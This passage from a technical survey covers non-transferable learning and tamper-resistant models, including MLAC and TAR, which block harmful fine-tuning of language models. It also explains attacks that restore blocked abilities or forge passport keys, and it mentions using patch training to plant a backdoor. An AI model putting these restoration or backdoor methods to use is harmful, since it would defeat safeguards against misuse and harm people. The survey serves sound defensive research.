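NTL reduced accuracy on the permitted domain by about one or two points, and accuracy on the blocked domain almost to the level of guessing. Some of the blocked abilities were weak to begin with. An ordinary network trained on MNIST classifies only 33.3% of SVHN's house numbers correctly, so an unauthorised user loses little when NTL reduces this to 13.1%. The transfer from MNIST-M to MNIST is a better demonstration, because only the background changes and an ordinary network classifies 97.0% of the MNIST digits correctly. NTL reduced this to 11.7%, while accuracy on the busy backgrounds of MNIST-M was still 89.2%.

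STL-10 is a collection of photographs much like CIFAR-10, and Wang and colleagues removed one class from each so that the remaining nine matched. With STL-10 permitted and CIFAR-10 blocked, the NTL network reached 85.4% accuracy on the permitted domain and 9.4% on the blocked one. When they varied $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.5, blocked accuracy stayed between 8.7% and 12.2%, but permitted accuracy was 88.0% at the lowest setting and 83.0% at the highest. A setting below the standard 0.1 would therefore have been enough for this pair.

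In the other direction, with CIFAR-10 permitted and STL-10 blocked, the result depended heavily on image size. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024) reran the 2021 method in *Improving Non-Transferable Representation Learning by Harnessing Content and Style*. On images 64 pixels wide, the method lowered permitted accuracy from 86.6% to 86.5% and blocked accuracy from 67.6% to 9.9%, which agrees with the original findings. At 32 pixels, permitted accuracy fell from 81.1% to 79.8%, but blocked accuracy fell only from 61.6% to 49.6%, which Hong and colleagues reasonably count as a failure. The two datasets contain similar photographs of the same things, and shrinking the images probably removes much of what an extractor could use to tell the datasets apart.

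### Proving ownership with a patch

The blocked domain can be a modified copy of the permitted data. An owner who wants to prove that a network is theirs can add a pattern, which Wang and colleagues call a patch, to the permitted images and use the patched copies as the blocked domain. The trained network then works normally on clean images and fails on patched ones. To test a suspected copy of the network, the owner compares its accuracy on the two kinds of image.

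The patch covers the whole image. It raises the red value of every pixel whose row or column number is even, which is three pixels in four. The increase is 20 on a scale of 255 for simple images such as MNIST, 80 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for VisDA. The patch has only a modest effect on an ordinary network, which scored 89.2% on CIFAR-10 without it and 81.7% with it. The NTL network scored 88.9% without the patch and 14.8% with it.

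Thieves can often remove a conventional watermark by fine-tuning the network, because the watermark depends on a memorised trigger that has little to do with the main task. Wang and colleagues expected NTL to last longer because the failure depends on a broad shift in features. They tried six removal methods, four of which fine-tune the network for 200 passes over the data.

| Removal method | What it does | Fine-tuning data | CIFAR-10 accuracy, patched / clean |
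|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 14.8% / 88.9% |
| FTAL | Fine-tunes every layer | 30% of the NTL training set | 13.5% / 89.0% |
| RTAL | Replaces the head with a random one, then fine-tunes every layer | 30% of the NTL training set | 14.9% / 88.8% |
| EWC | Adjusts the learning rate according to how much each weight matters | 30% of the NTL training set | 15.0% / 89.4% |
| AU | Adds unlabelled images, using the network's own guesses as labels | 30% of the NTL training set, plus as many images from other domains | 14.8% / 89.5% |

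Results on the other seven datasets were similar. Patched accuracy after these four attacks ranged from 9.1% to 16.3%. In one of the remaining two tests, Wang and colleagues trained a second watermark into the network, a small white corner on one fifteenth of the training images. In the other, they deleted 70% of the network's weights. They concluded that the ownership test is robust to removal.

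How much this shows depends on the fine-tuning data. The paper describes it as 30% of the "training set that has been learned by NTL", but doesn't specify whether it included patched images. If it did, and those images had correct labels, then the network learned nothing about the blocked domain from 200 passes of training on it, which would be very surprising for a method with no defence against retraining. More likely, the attacker had only clean images, about 2,400 of them if the percentage refers to the 8,000 permitted ones. The unlabelled images in AU wouldn't have helped much either, since their labels came from the network under attack.

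On that reading, the experiment shows that the block survives fine-tuning on the permitted domain, which is useful in an ownership dispute. The RTAL result also indicates how the block works. A new head trained only on clean images still failed on patched ones, so the extractor must have been giving patched images different features, as the MMD term was designed to make it do. A head trained on correctly labelled patched images might have done far better, but the experiment did not test this.

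Even fine-tuning on permitted data can weaken the block. *Your Transferability Barrier Is Fragile* (2024) describes an attack that uses only 10% of the permitted data and improves accuracy on the blocked data by up to 72%.

The patch also does not prevent a false claim of ownership, the problem that led Fan, Ng and Chan to invent passports. Someone who obtained the network could search for another pattern that made it fail and present that as their own secret. Wang and colleagues defer the question of whether anyone can forge a patch. They also point out that a dishonest publisher could use the same training to plant a backdoor, so that the network works until someone shows it a patched image.

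### H-NTL: separating content from style

Hong and colleagues argue that the 2021 objective can produce good scores for the wrong reasons. They imagine a wildlife park that trains a classifier to distinguish camels from sheep and doesn't want a zoo to use it. In the park's photographs, the camels are usually in the desert and the sheep on grassland. The animal is the image's content, which determines the label. Everything else, including the background, is style.

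Ideally the network would recognise the animals in the park's photographs and respond only to the enclosures in the zoo's. But the 2021 objective requires only that labels be predictable in one domain and not in the other, and that the features differ. A network could satisfy it by learning that desert means "camel", which Hong and colleagues call a spurious correlation. It could also learn that, in a zoo, a camel's shape is unrelated to the label "camel", which they call fake independence. Neither is reliable, because a camel photographed on grass in the park might be classified as a sheep, and a small change in the zoo's photographs might let the network recognise its animals again.

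Their method, H-NTL, therefore separates content from style before training the classifier. It assumes that content $C$ and style $S$ together produce the image, and that content alone determines the label and style alone the domain. Content and style may still be correlated, as camels and deserts are.

The separation uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and learns to rebuild the image from it. This one has two encoders, which produce a content code $c$ and a style code $s$. For each image $x$ with label $y$ and domain $d$, training maximises the average of

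$$\log p(y\mid c) + \log p(d\mid s) + \log p(x\mid c,s) - \mathrm{KL}_c - \mathrm{KL}_s$$

The first term is high when a classifier can predict the label from the content code, and the second is high when another classifier can predict the domain from the style code. The third requires the two codes together to contain enough information to rebuild the image. The last two are penalties that keep each code close to a standard normal distribution. Images of the same class should have similar content codes regardless of domain.

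Hong and colleagues then freeze the autoencoder and use it to teach the classifier that the owner will release, $f$. Let $h$ be the part of the autoencoder that predicts labels from content codes. For a permitted image $x_p$ and a blocked image $x_b$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert f(x_p) - h(c(x_p))\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x_b) - h(s(x_b))\rVert^2$$

On permitted images, the classifier learns to match the class scores that $h$ gives from the content. On blocked images, it learns to match the scores that $h$ gives from the style code. Those scores should bear little relation to the animal in the picture. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two objectives. H-NTL also needs no caps, because it gives the classifier definite scores to match and a squared difference can't fall below zero. The 2021 method needs them because it rewards ever larger errors on blocked images.

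The table below shows averages over three runs. Each cell gives accuracy on permitted data, then accuracy on blocked data. OfficeHome contains pictures of everyday objects in several styles.

| Permitted to blocked domain | Ordinary network | 2021 method | H-NTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-M to MNIST, 32 pixels | 94.3% / 97.5% | 88.3% / 8.5% | 93.1% / 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10, 32 pixels | 81.1% / 61.6% | 79.8% / 49.6% | 80.6% / 28.1% |
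| CIFAR-10 to STL-10, 64 pixels | 86.6% / 67.6% | 86.5% / 9.9% | 87.6% / 9.6% |
| VisDA, 64 pixels | 93.4% / 35.6% | 93.3% / 8.5% | 94.6% / 8.2% |
| OfficeHome, 64 pixels | 75.6% / 31.6% | 74.1% / 22.3% | 76.4% / 6.7% |

H-NTL and the 2021 method block about equally well on VisDA and on the larger CIFAR-10 images, where H-NTL is only about a point more accurate on the permitted domain. H-NTL does much better on OfficeHome, and on the digits it preserves almost five more points of permitted accuracy. On the small CIFAR-10 images, it reduces accuracy on the blocked domain much further than the 2021 method does, but only to 28.1%, which is well above chance.

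H-NTL also worked better than the 2021 method when the domains were almost the same. Hong and colleagues used patched images as the blocked domain and made the patch progressively fainter. The 2021 method blocked less and less as the patch faded, while H-NTL was barely affected on STL-10 and not at all on CIFAR-10.

Removing parts of the method showed that the block comes from the style guidance. Without it, the classifier scored 72.4% on STL-10 at 64 pixels, better than the ordinary network's 67.6%. The content codes had made the classifier more transferable, and only the training on blocked images reversed that. Without the content guidance, accuracy on CIFAR-10, the permitted domain, fell to 10.8%.

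The method depends on style predicting the label poorly in the blocked domain. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025), a survey, likewise attributes the block to the assumption that style is roughly independent of content. If the zoo kept all its camels on sand and all its sheep on straw, the style code would identify the animal, and a classifier that copied scores based on style might still be useful to the zoo.

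Style also determines which of its two behaviours the classifier shows. Someone who cut a camel out of a zoo photograph and pasted it into a desert might therefore get the right answer without changing the weights. Hong and colleagues raise this kind of disguise as a danger for earlier methods, but any method that restricts data by appearance would have difficulty ruling it out, because the network treats a sufficiently altered blocked image as a permitted one.

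## Self-destructing models, 2022 to 2023: making harmful adaptation costly

NTL's objective doesn't account for anyone retraining the network. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues added a simulated attacker, so that training depends on how well the model does the blocked task after the attacker fine-tunes it. They presented the idea at a workshop in 2022 and published a longer version in 2023.

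"Self-Destructing Models" used a language model and two tasks on the same text. The permitted task was identifying a person's profession, and the blocked task was identifying their gender. An NTL classifier can fail on blocked images because they look different from permitted ones. Here the inputs are identical, so the defender has to make the blocked task harder to learn without damaging the model's ability to learn the permitted one.

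When someone attacks a self-destructing model of this kind, the model is meant to make little progress on the blocked task, not to lose its general ability as the name might suggest. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), a survey of fifteen defences, therefore groups it with methods that obstruct harmful learning and puts methods that cause a collapse in a separate category.

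### The task-blocking problem

Pre-trained weights are a good starting point for almost any task. Henderson and colleagues wanted weights that are a good starting point for permitted tasks but no better than random weights for a blocked task. They call this problem task blocking.

Pre-training can save an attacker data, computation or both, and the paper defines a measure for each. Let $D_n$ be a set of $n$ examples of the blocked task, $F$ the fine-tuning procedures the attacker can afford to try, and $M$ the accuracy of the result. If $\theta$ is the released model's weights and $\theta^r$ a random set, the benefit of the released model is

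$$E_n(\theta) = \max_{f\in F} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f\in F} M\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big)$$

The second term is the from-scratch baseline. The defender wants $E_n$ to be zero or less, averaged over several values of $n$.

With plenty of data, even a random network may learn the task, in which case pre-training only helps the attacker get there faster. The other measure therefore compares how much computation a random network and the released model need to reach the same accuracy. If a random network takes 10,000 steps to reach 80% and the released model takes 1,000, the released weights save the attacker 9,000 steps. Henderson and colleagues tested only the data measure and left computation for later work.

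### MLAC: simulating the attacker during training

Their algorithm is meta-learned adversarial censoring, or MLAC. It adapts an idea from meta-learning, in which researchers look for starting weights that a few training steps will turn into a good model for a new task. MLAC looks for starting weights that the same few steps will leave bad at the blocked task. Each round of training has five steps:

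1. Copy the current weights $\theta$, add an output layer for the blocked task, and fine-tune the copy on blocked data for $K$ steps. Keep the weights after each step, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_K$.
2. Measure the blocked loss at each of those $K$ points on a new batch of data, and the permitted loss at $\theta$.
3. Change $\theta$ to lower the permitted loss and raise the average of the blocked losses.
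4. Change the simulated attacker's initial output layer and learning rate to lower that same average, so that the attack improves along with the defence.
5. Improve the output layer for the permitted task.

The first step is the inner loop, which plays the attacker. The others make up the outer loop, which uses the result of the attack to adjust the weights it started from. The update in step 3 is

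$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big(L_{\text{perm}}(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\text{block}}(\theta_k)\Big)$$

The retain term, $L_{\text{perm}}$, stops training from simply wrecking the network. The suppression term resembles NTL's, but measures the loss after fine-tuning has begun.

Suppose the blocked loss is 3.0 at one setting of the weights, and four attack steps reduce it to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. At another setting it starts at 0.69, the loss from guessing between two equally likely classes, and the same steps give 0.69, 0.68, 0.68 and 0.67. A defender who looked only at the released model would choose the first setting, where the loss is much higher. Under MLAC, the second setting scores better because its average loss over the attack steps is 0.68, compared with 0.30 for the first.

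To raise the loss after an attack, the outer loop has to work out how changing the starting weights would change the result. For a single inner step with learning rate $\alpha$, $\theta_1 = \theta - \alpha\nabla L_{\text{block}}(\theta)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{block}}(\theta_1) = (I - \alpha H)\,\nabla L_{\text{block}}(\theta_1)$$

Here $\nabla L_{\text{block}}(\theta_1)$ on the right is the ordinary gradient at $\theta_1$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the blocked loss at $\theta$. The Hessian describes how the slope changes as the weights move, so the update can favour weights where following the gradient does little to help the attacker. With more inner steps, the calculation has to pass back through each one, which becomes computationally demanding for a large model.

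MLAC also counters the relabelling trick that weakens NTL, which in a two-class task means swapping the labels. Before measuring the loss on the blocked task, Henderson and colleagues apply the best linear correction to the model's scores, which undoes any swap. The correction can also multiply every score by zero, making the classes equally likely, so the corrected loss can't exceed 0.69 and training can't raise it by making the model confidently wrong.

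### Gender and profession in short biographies

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on *Bias in Bios*, a dataset of professional biographies labelled with each person's gender and profession. The permitted task was predicting profession, and the blocked task was predicting gender. They present this as a small demonstration, but point out that a government could use the same kind of classification to identify members of a persecuted group from their writing or records.

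With the original text, a randomly initialised network learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from just ten biographies, presumably by using the pronouns. A pre-trained model could hardly do better, so pre-training gave almost no benefit for a defence to remove. Henderson and colleagues therefore replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their".

Henderson and colleagues used MLAC to train BERT-tiny, a miniature version of Google's BERT language model, for 50,000 outer steps. They then simulated attackers with 20, 50, 100 or 200 labelled biographies. For each attack, an automatic search tried 50 combinations of learning rate, batch size, number of steps and frozen layers. The search chose among them using the full evaluation set, which a real attacker with 20 examples wouldn't have. They repeated the process six times with different random seeds and samples.

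At every data budget, the protected model ended up almost exactly as accurate at identifying gender as the randomly initialised one. The workshop version of *Self-Destructing Models* (Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues, 2022) plots these results on a scale from 55% to 80% and gives no table of exact accuracies.

The same experiment also tested adversarial censoring, an older method that trains a network to remove information about the blocked task from its features but doesn't simulate fine-tuning. It made no visible difference to the attacker's performance. MLAC without its inner loop and score correction is equivalent to adversarial censoring, so the comparison is good evidence that the simulated attack matters. Simulating 16 fine-tuning steps was enough to bring the attacker close to the random baseline, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps. The score correction helped only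 slightly.

The protected model learned the permitted task, identifying professions, from a few examples better than ordinary BERT-tiny did. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours MLAC, because the retain term had already trained the model on professions. They didn't test whether the model could still learn other harmless tasks.

The attackers also used the same dataset as the simulated attackers, and much the same kind of fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues left related datasets and other ways of fine-tuning, such as adapters (small trainable modules added to a frozen network), for future work. Both have caused problems for later defences. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four methods in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* and found that changing the attacker's data, fine-tuning strategy or initial weights greatly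 weakened the protection.

### Whom a higher cost deters

Henderson and colleagues argue that task blocking would deter some people from misusing a model by increasing the data, computation and skill they need, though they don't claim it would make misuse impossible. It would add another obstacle to existing controls, each of which they find can fail once the weights are public. Export controls on chips make pre-training harder but do little to stop someone adapting a finished model on ordinary hardware. Licences need enforcement, possibly in countries that won't cooperate. Restricted access didn't prevent Meta's Llama weights from leaking in 2023, and users can remove an image generator's safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

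How many people give up depends on their cheapest alternative. If $C$ is the cost of obtaining the harmful ability by a given route, the attacker pays

$$\min(C_{\text{protected}},\ C_{\text{scratch}},\ C_{\text{other model}})$$

Suppose adapting the unprotected model costs \$500, adapting the protected one costs \$20,000, and training from scratch costs \$50,000. The defence deters anyone who values the misuse at between \$500 and \$20,000. If adapting a different open model for the same misuse costs \$800, the defence deters only those who value the misuse at between \$500 and \$800.

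Henderson and colleagues observe that when access to one model is restricted but an equally capable model is openly available, "malicious actors can simply turn to this alternative". The same applies to task blocking, so the defence is most useful on a model that is clearly better than every unprotected one, or when all the developers of comparable models adopt it. Sharing also weakens deterrence, because once one well-funded attacker has restored the blocked ability and published the weights, everyone else can download them.

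Attackers with large budgets are a problem even when they have no alternative model to use, and the experiment on biographies only tested fine-tuning on up to 200 examples. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) defines a model's resistance as strong if it withstands unlimited training, and weak if overcoming it takes more training steps than the attacker's budget allows. Weak resistance is enough for the economic argument, but only if the defender estimates the attacker's budget correctly.

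The attacker sets that budget after seeing the model. Zloczower and colleagues tested six newer defences against longer attacks, fine-tuning the protected language models for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than on release, although in some it had also lost general ability. MLAC wasn't among the six, but it shares the weakness they identify, because the defender trains against a short simulated attack and can't enforce anything afterwards. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) likewise describes its method as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

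There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that MLAC could provide strong resistance. Henderson and colleagues picture the protected weights at a local optimum or saddle point of the blocked task, where fine-tuning tends to get stuck. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cite results suggesting that bad local optima are rare in deep networks and computationally intractable to find, and that adding noise to training can escape them. These results are compatible with the biography experiment, where MLAC only had to make a small model learn as slowly as a randomly initialized one from a few hundred examples. Henderson and colleagues also expected that an attacker could escape by resetting parts of the network, but argued that this would lose some of the value of pre-training.

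### MLAC on a larger language model

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) adapted MLAC to a modern text-generating model to compare it with their own method, TAR. TAR also simulates fine-tuning attacks, but needs less computation because it uses an approximation that avoids calculating gradients through every attack step. They tried to block expert knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity.

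Maximising the attacker's loss without a cap made training diverge across a range of settings, so Tamirisa and colleagues capped the loss at that of a model that assigns every token the same probability. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. Each cell shows MLAC's accuracy, then TAR's.

| Blocked subject | General knowledge, before attack | Blocked subject, before attack | Blocked subject, average after attacks |
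|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 49.1% / 54.7% | 31.2% / 28.1% | 50.6% / 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% / 56.5% | 29.9% / 28.4% | 33.6% / 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 36.0% / 60.7% | 26.6% / 23.6% | 35.1% / 28.6% |

MLAC resisted attacks fairly well in chemical security, but attackers raised its biosecurity score by more than 19 points. The model protected for cybersecurity was poor at general knowledge even before any attack. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, and their version of MLAC isn't identical to the original. Still, the results show that MLAC's success with BERT-tiny isn't easy to reproduce in other settings.

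Tamirisa and colleagues also found a likely reason. When the defender maximised the attacker's prediction loss, the model learned to make that loss very high for the first few attack steps, but it stayed low at later steps. Averaging the loss over the whole attack can reward a model for only delaying the attacker. TAR instead trains the attacked model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens, which eventually disrupted the simulated attack at every step.

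Wang and colleagues, who developed the self-destructive language models of 2025, argue that Henderson and colleagues didn't adapt the permitted and blocked objectives to each other, which leaves the model vulnerable to large learning rates or a lot of harmful data. This gap appears in MLAC's formula, which includes the permitted loss only at the released weights $\theta$, not at the attacked weights $\theta_1$ to $\theta_K$. If a large step moves the weights past the region where the blocked task is hard to learn, nothing in the objective makes the model worse at other tasks.

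The evidence for this criticism is indirect. Wang and colleagues did not test MLAC because they considered TAR an improved version of it. Most of the rival defences they tested, including TAR, became much more harmful at high learning rates while keeping their general ability. In the original experiment, however, the attacker's search included the learning rate and still found nothing much better than random weights. SEAM, the method Wang and colleagues propose, couples the two objectives through their gradients.

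## How locked and non-transferable classifiers were restored, 2023 to 2025

Passports and NTL both performed well in their inventors' tests. From 2023, other researchers published restoration attacks, which recover the performance an owner has removed from a protected model. Some attacks need only a small sample of permitted data, others use images from the blocked domain, and one works by querying the model, without access to its weights. Attacks that need only permitted data are the most troublesome for an owner, because every legitimate user has some.

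### Permitted data only: forging a passport

In *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) attacked the passport layers that Fan, Ng and Chan had proposed in 2019. Their attacker has the network's weights and usually at most a tenth of the training data, but not the passport. The passport layers are easy to find because their scales and shifts are missing from the weights file.

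Fan and colleagues had already tried searching for the missing numbers directly, with limited success, which they attributed to the scales rarely changing sign during training. A scale that starts at 0.5 and should be −0.5 has to pass through zero, where its channel stops responding to the input, and small steps tend to leave it positive. Chen and colleagues therefore used a small fully connected network to produce all of a layer's scales together, and trained that network too, instead of adjusting the scales one at a time. One change to the network's weights moves many scales at once, which makes it easier for some of them to cross zero.

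The attack also requires that more than one passport work. To test this, Chen and colleagues took a ResNet-18 with a single passport layer, started its 64 scales with various combinations of signs, and retrained with all the data. Accuracy stayed close to the real passport's 94.70%, although only about 60% of the signs matched the owner's, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The table compares the attack with a direct search for scales and shifts. Caltech-256 is a collection of photographs in 256 categories.

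| Protected network | Attacker's data | Real passport | Direct search | Chen and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 images | 90.2% | 83.6% | 88.2% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 images | 90.2% | 64.8% | 84.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 5,000 images | 75.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1,000 images | 75.1% | 53.9% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-18, Caltech-256 | 10% of training set | 55.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% |

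According to the abstract, the gap from the real passport is less than two percentage points. That is true of some of these networks, but the gap on Caltech-256 is more than seven points. The attacker doesn't need the owner's images, either. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images that the owner had never used, the attack reached 92.17% on a ResNet-18 whose real passport gave 93.12%. With 2,000 such images, it reached 85.67%. These comparisons don't include a network trained from scratch on the attacker's images, so they don't show exactly how much the stolen weights contributed to the accuracy, but a new network trained on a thousand small images would not normally come close to 84%.

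A forged passport also undermines the owner's proof of ownership, which is stored in the signs of the scale factors. On an AlexNet with five passport layers, the forgery had the opposite sign from the original in 80% of places and reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point. The thief can then use a working passport with a different signature to make a false claim of ownership, which passports were supposed to prevent.

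Chen and colleagues suggested two repairs but didn't test them. An owner could use a secret key to choose where the passport layers go, or could tie the signature to the network's activations (the numbers that pass between layers) instead of its weights. Hiding the layers would help only if attackers could no longer find them by their missing scales.

### Permitted data only: distorting the images

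*Your Transferability Barrier Is Fragile* (Hong, Shen and Liu, 2024) presents TransNTL, an attack on NTL that needs the model's weights and a tenth of the permitted data, but no blocked images.

Hong, Shen and Liu's restoration method exploits a side effect of NTL training, which also makes classifiers less accurate on noisy images from the permitted domain. They tested classifiers with MNIST as the permitted domain and MNIST-M as the blocked one, adding random noise to the MNIST digits. At a moderate noise level, an ordinary classifier still got 95.6% right, but the NTL classifier got only 66.1%. Accuracy fell to 9.1% with CUTI, a 2023 successor to NTL that also trains the network to fail on blocked images redrawn in the permitted domain's style. Noisy MNIST digits are not in the blocked domain, so the owner had no reason to want the classifiers to fail on them.

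The classifiers made much the same errors as on blocked images. They were extremely confident and put most images into a single class, the same one they gave to blocked images. Hong, Shen and Liu attribute this to how the loss behaves near the trained weights. When the weights change slightly, the loss rises steeply on the permitted domain but changes less on the blocked domain. Flat minima often go with behaviour that generalises well, so the researchers conclude that the classifiers' failure on blocked images extends to unfamiliar images more readily than their accuracy on permitted ones. The plots are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

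An attacker can therefore trigger the failure by distorting permitted images, and then train the network to remove it. TransNTL fine-tunes the network on correctly labelled permitted images and adds a penalty when its prediction for a distorted image differs from its prediction for the clean one. It also moves the weights towards a flatter minimum. The table shows accuracy on the blocked domain before and after the attack.

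| Permitted to blocked domain | Ordinary network | NTL, before and after | CUTI, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to other digits | 47.5% | 12.2%, 37.6% | 8.7%, 48.4% |
| SVHN to other digits | 54.7% | 10.6%, 48.2% | 10.9%, 55.3% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 68.5% | 10.1%, 49.7% | 9.9%, 62.3% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 62.4% | 11.1%, 60.3% | 10.2%, 65.2% |
| VisDA renderings to photographs | 34.0% | 5.5%, 22.5% | 10.3%, 31.2% |

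Accuracy on the permitted domain never fell by more than five points. CUTI was the easier of the two to restore, and in three rows it did slightly better on the blocked domain than a network that was never protected.

The largest gains were in networks that used a patch to prove ownership. On patched VisDA images, NTL's accuracy rose from 16.3% to 85.3%, and CUTI's from 17.6% to 89.3%. The attacked NTL network scored 91.3% on clean images, so the owner would have a gap of only six points as evidence of ownership. The attack was less effective on CIFAR-10, where NTL's accuracy on patched images rose from 9.5% to 38.3%, while an ordinary network scored 61.5%.

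### Why NTL had withstood watermark removal

These results seem to conflict with the 2021 tests, in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned NTL networks for 200 passes without weakening the block. According to *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, those tests used up to 30% of the permitted domain's data, which supports the reading that the attackers had no patched images. A simplified classifier shows why access to patched images matters.

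Let $a$ measure how far an image's appearance departs from the permitted domain, and let the score for class $k$ be

$$\text{score}_k = s_k + w_k\,a$$

where $s_k$ is the evidence from the object's shape. Suppose a picture of a cat gives $s = 8$ for "cat" and 0 for "truck", and NTL training has set $w = 1$ for "truck" and 0 for every other class. On a permitted photograph $a = 0$, and "cat" wins by 8 to 0. On a blocked photograph with $a = 50$, "truck" wins by 50 to 8. The error is confident, and every blocked image gets the same label.

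Fine-tuning on permitted images can't correct this. The gradient for $w_k$ is proportional to $a$, which is zero on all of them, so the weight for "truck" stays at 1 however long the attacker trains. Permitted images don't activate the features that mark an image as blocked, and the network already classifies them well. In Hong, Shen and Liu's experiment, plain fine-tuning on a tenth of CIFAR-10 left accuracy on STL-10 unchanged at 10.1%.

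A distorted permitted image might have $a = 10$. "Truck" then beats "cat" by 10 to 8, which contradicts the network's answer to the clean image, so training lowers the weight for "truck". Once that weight falls to 0.1, the network also recognises the cat in the blocked photograph, by 8 to 5. The distortion only has to cause the same failure, not look like the blocked domain. On the real network, the penalty for inconsistent answers raised STL-10 accuracy to 44.8%, and the flatter minimum raised it further to 49.7%.

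For blocked images with correct labels, $a = 50$, so the gradient for the faulty weight is large. The labels also push the feature extractor to separate the blocked classes, which permitted images never do. This is why NTL's protection could survive watermark removal but failed when Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on CIFAR-10, the blocked domain.

The earlier robustness wasn't perfect even against fine-tuning on permitted data. When Hong, Shen and Liu repeated RTAL, the 2021 attack that starts from a random head, NTL's accuracy on patched VisDA images rose from 16.3% to 33.4%, whereas Wang and colleagues had seen almost no change. Patched images differ only slightly from clean ones, so clean images may activate some of the same features.

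### A repair that held on one pair of datasets

Hong, Shen and Liu also proposed a repair, which adds their attack's penalty to the original NTL training. For a permitted image $x$ and a collection of distortions $p$, the network $f$ pays

$$\max_{p}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(f(p(x)),\, f(x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is zero when two sets of class probabilities agree, so this term measures the largest disagreement that any distortion causes. A network trained this way should already classify distorted images correctly before its release, leaving no failure for TransNTL to repair.

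The repair was also tested on CUTI. With CIFAR-10 permitted and STL-10 blocked, the repaired network scored 10.0% on blocked images both before and after the TransNTL attack, and its permitted accuracy hardly changed. On VisDA, the attack raised blocked accuracy from 7.0% to 23.6% with the repair and from 10.3% to 31.2% without it, so the repair removed only about a fifth of the attacker's gain.

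These tests used the attack the repair was built to stop. An attacker who chose distortions the owner hadn't used in training might do better, and the repair has no specific defense against an attacker who has blocked images.

### Blocked images, with and without labels

*Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* includes a benchmark, NTLBench, which applies the same training and attacks to five protection methods: NTL, CUTI, H-NTL, SOPHON and CUPI, a 2024 method closely related to CUTI. The benchmark doesn't include the repaired version of CUTI. Two of the paper's three authors also worked on both H-NTL and TransNTL.

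NTLBench covers nine groups of datasets and fifteen attacks. Five attacks, including TransNTL, fine-tune on permitted data. Four fine-tune on labelled blocked data. These four change either all the layers or only the last one, and they start with either the existing last layer or a random replacement. The other six use unlabelled blocked images. They come from source-free domain adaptation, which adapts a trained network to new images without its original training data, mostly by learning from the network's own predictions.

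Some of the methods worked poorly even before any attack. On Office-Home, the dataset of everyday objects, NTL lowered blocked accuracy only from 36.9% to 32.4%. On DomainNet, which has six visual domains, NTL lowered blocked accuracy from 9.9% to 1.4%, but permitted accuracy also fell, from 45.6% to 7.6%. With CUPI, permitted accuracy on DomainNet was 0.8%. Results on digits and on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 were much better, so the small datasets used in most of this research may make the methods look more effective than they are.

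The published attack results cover CIFAR-10 and STL-10 with one type of network. The attacker has 10% as much data as the training set and makes up to 50 passes over that data. The table gives the most successful attack of each kind, with accuracy on permitted data first and on blocked data second. An ordinary network scores 88.2% and 65.7%.

| Method | As released | Permitted data (TransNTL) | Labelled blocked data | Unlabelled blocked data |
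|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 83.9% / 9.9% | 81.7% / 44.3% | 23.9% / 37.8% | 71.5% / 52.8% |
| CUTI | 85.1% / 10.7% | 81.3% / 61.0% | 13.3% / 15.9% | 76.1% / 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 87.2% / 9.9% | 86.3% / 63.7% | 84.7% / 53.3% | 85.0% / 42.1% |
| SOPHON | 69.5% / 24.8% | 83.8% / 60.1% | 68.0% / 72.9% | 64.8% / 56.7% |
| CUPI | 86.0% / 11.3% | 83.1% / 60.6% | 51.9% / 58.4% | 82.4% / 43.6% |

No protection method withstood the TransNTL attack. The four ordinary kinds of fine-tuning on permitted data did not restore classifiers protected by NTL, CUTI or CUPI, whose accuracy on blocked images stayed between 9% and 12%. With the same fine-tuning, accuracy reached at most 16.2% for H-NTL and 38.1% for SOPHON.

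Retraining only the last layer on labelled blocked images also failed, with accuracy for NTL, CUTI, H-NTL and CUPI staying between 9% and 13%. This attack would have worked on the simplified classifier above, because a new last layer could still use the evidence about shape. In the real networks, that evidence seems to be gone, or at least hard to use, by the time an image reaches the last layer. This suggests that NTL's attempt to change the features themselves at least partly succeeded.

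Fine-tuning every layer on labelled blocked data restored accuracy on such data to more than 50% for H-NTL, SOPHON and CUPI. No attack of this kind got CUTI above 15.9%, but the attack also cut CUTI's accuracy on permitted data to 13.3%, leaving the network of little use for anything. The attack did much of the same damage to NTL.

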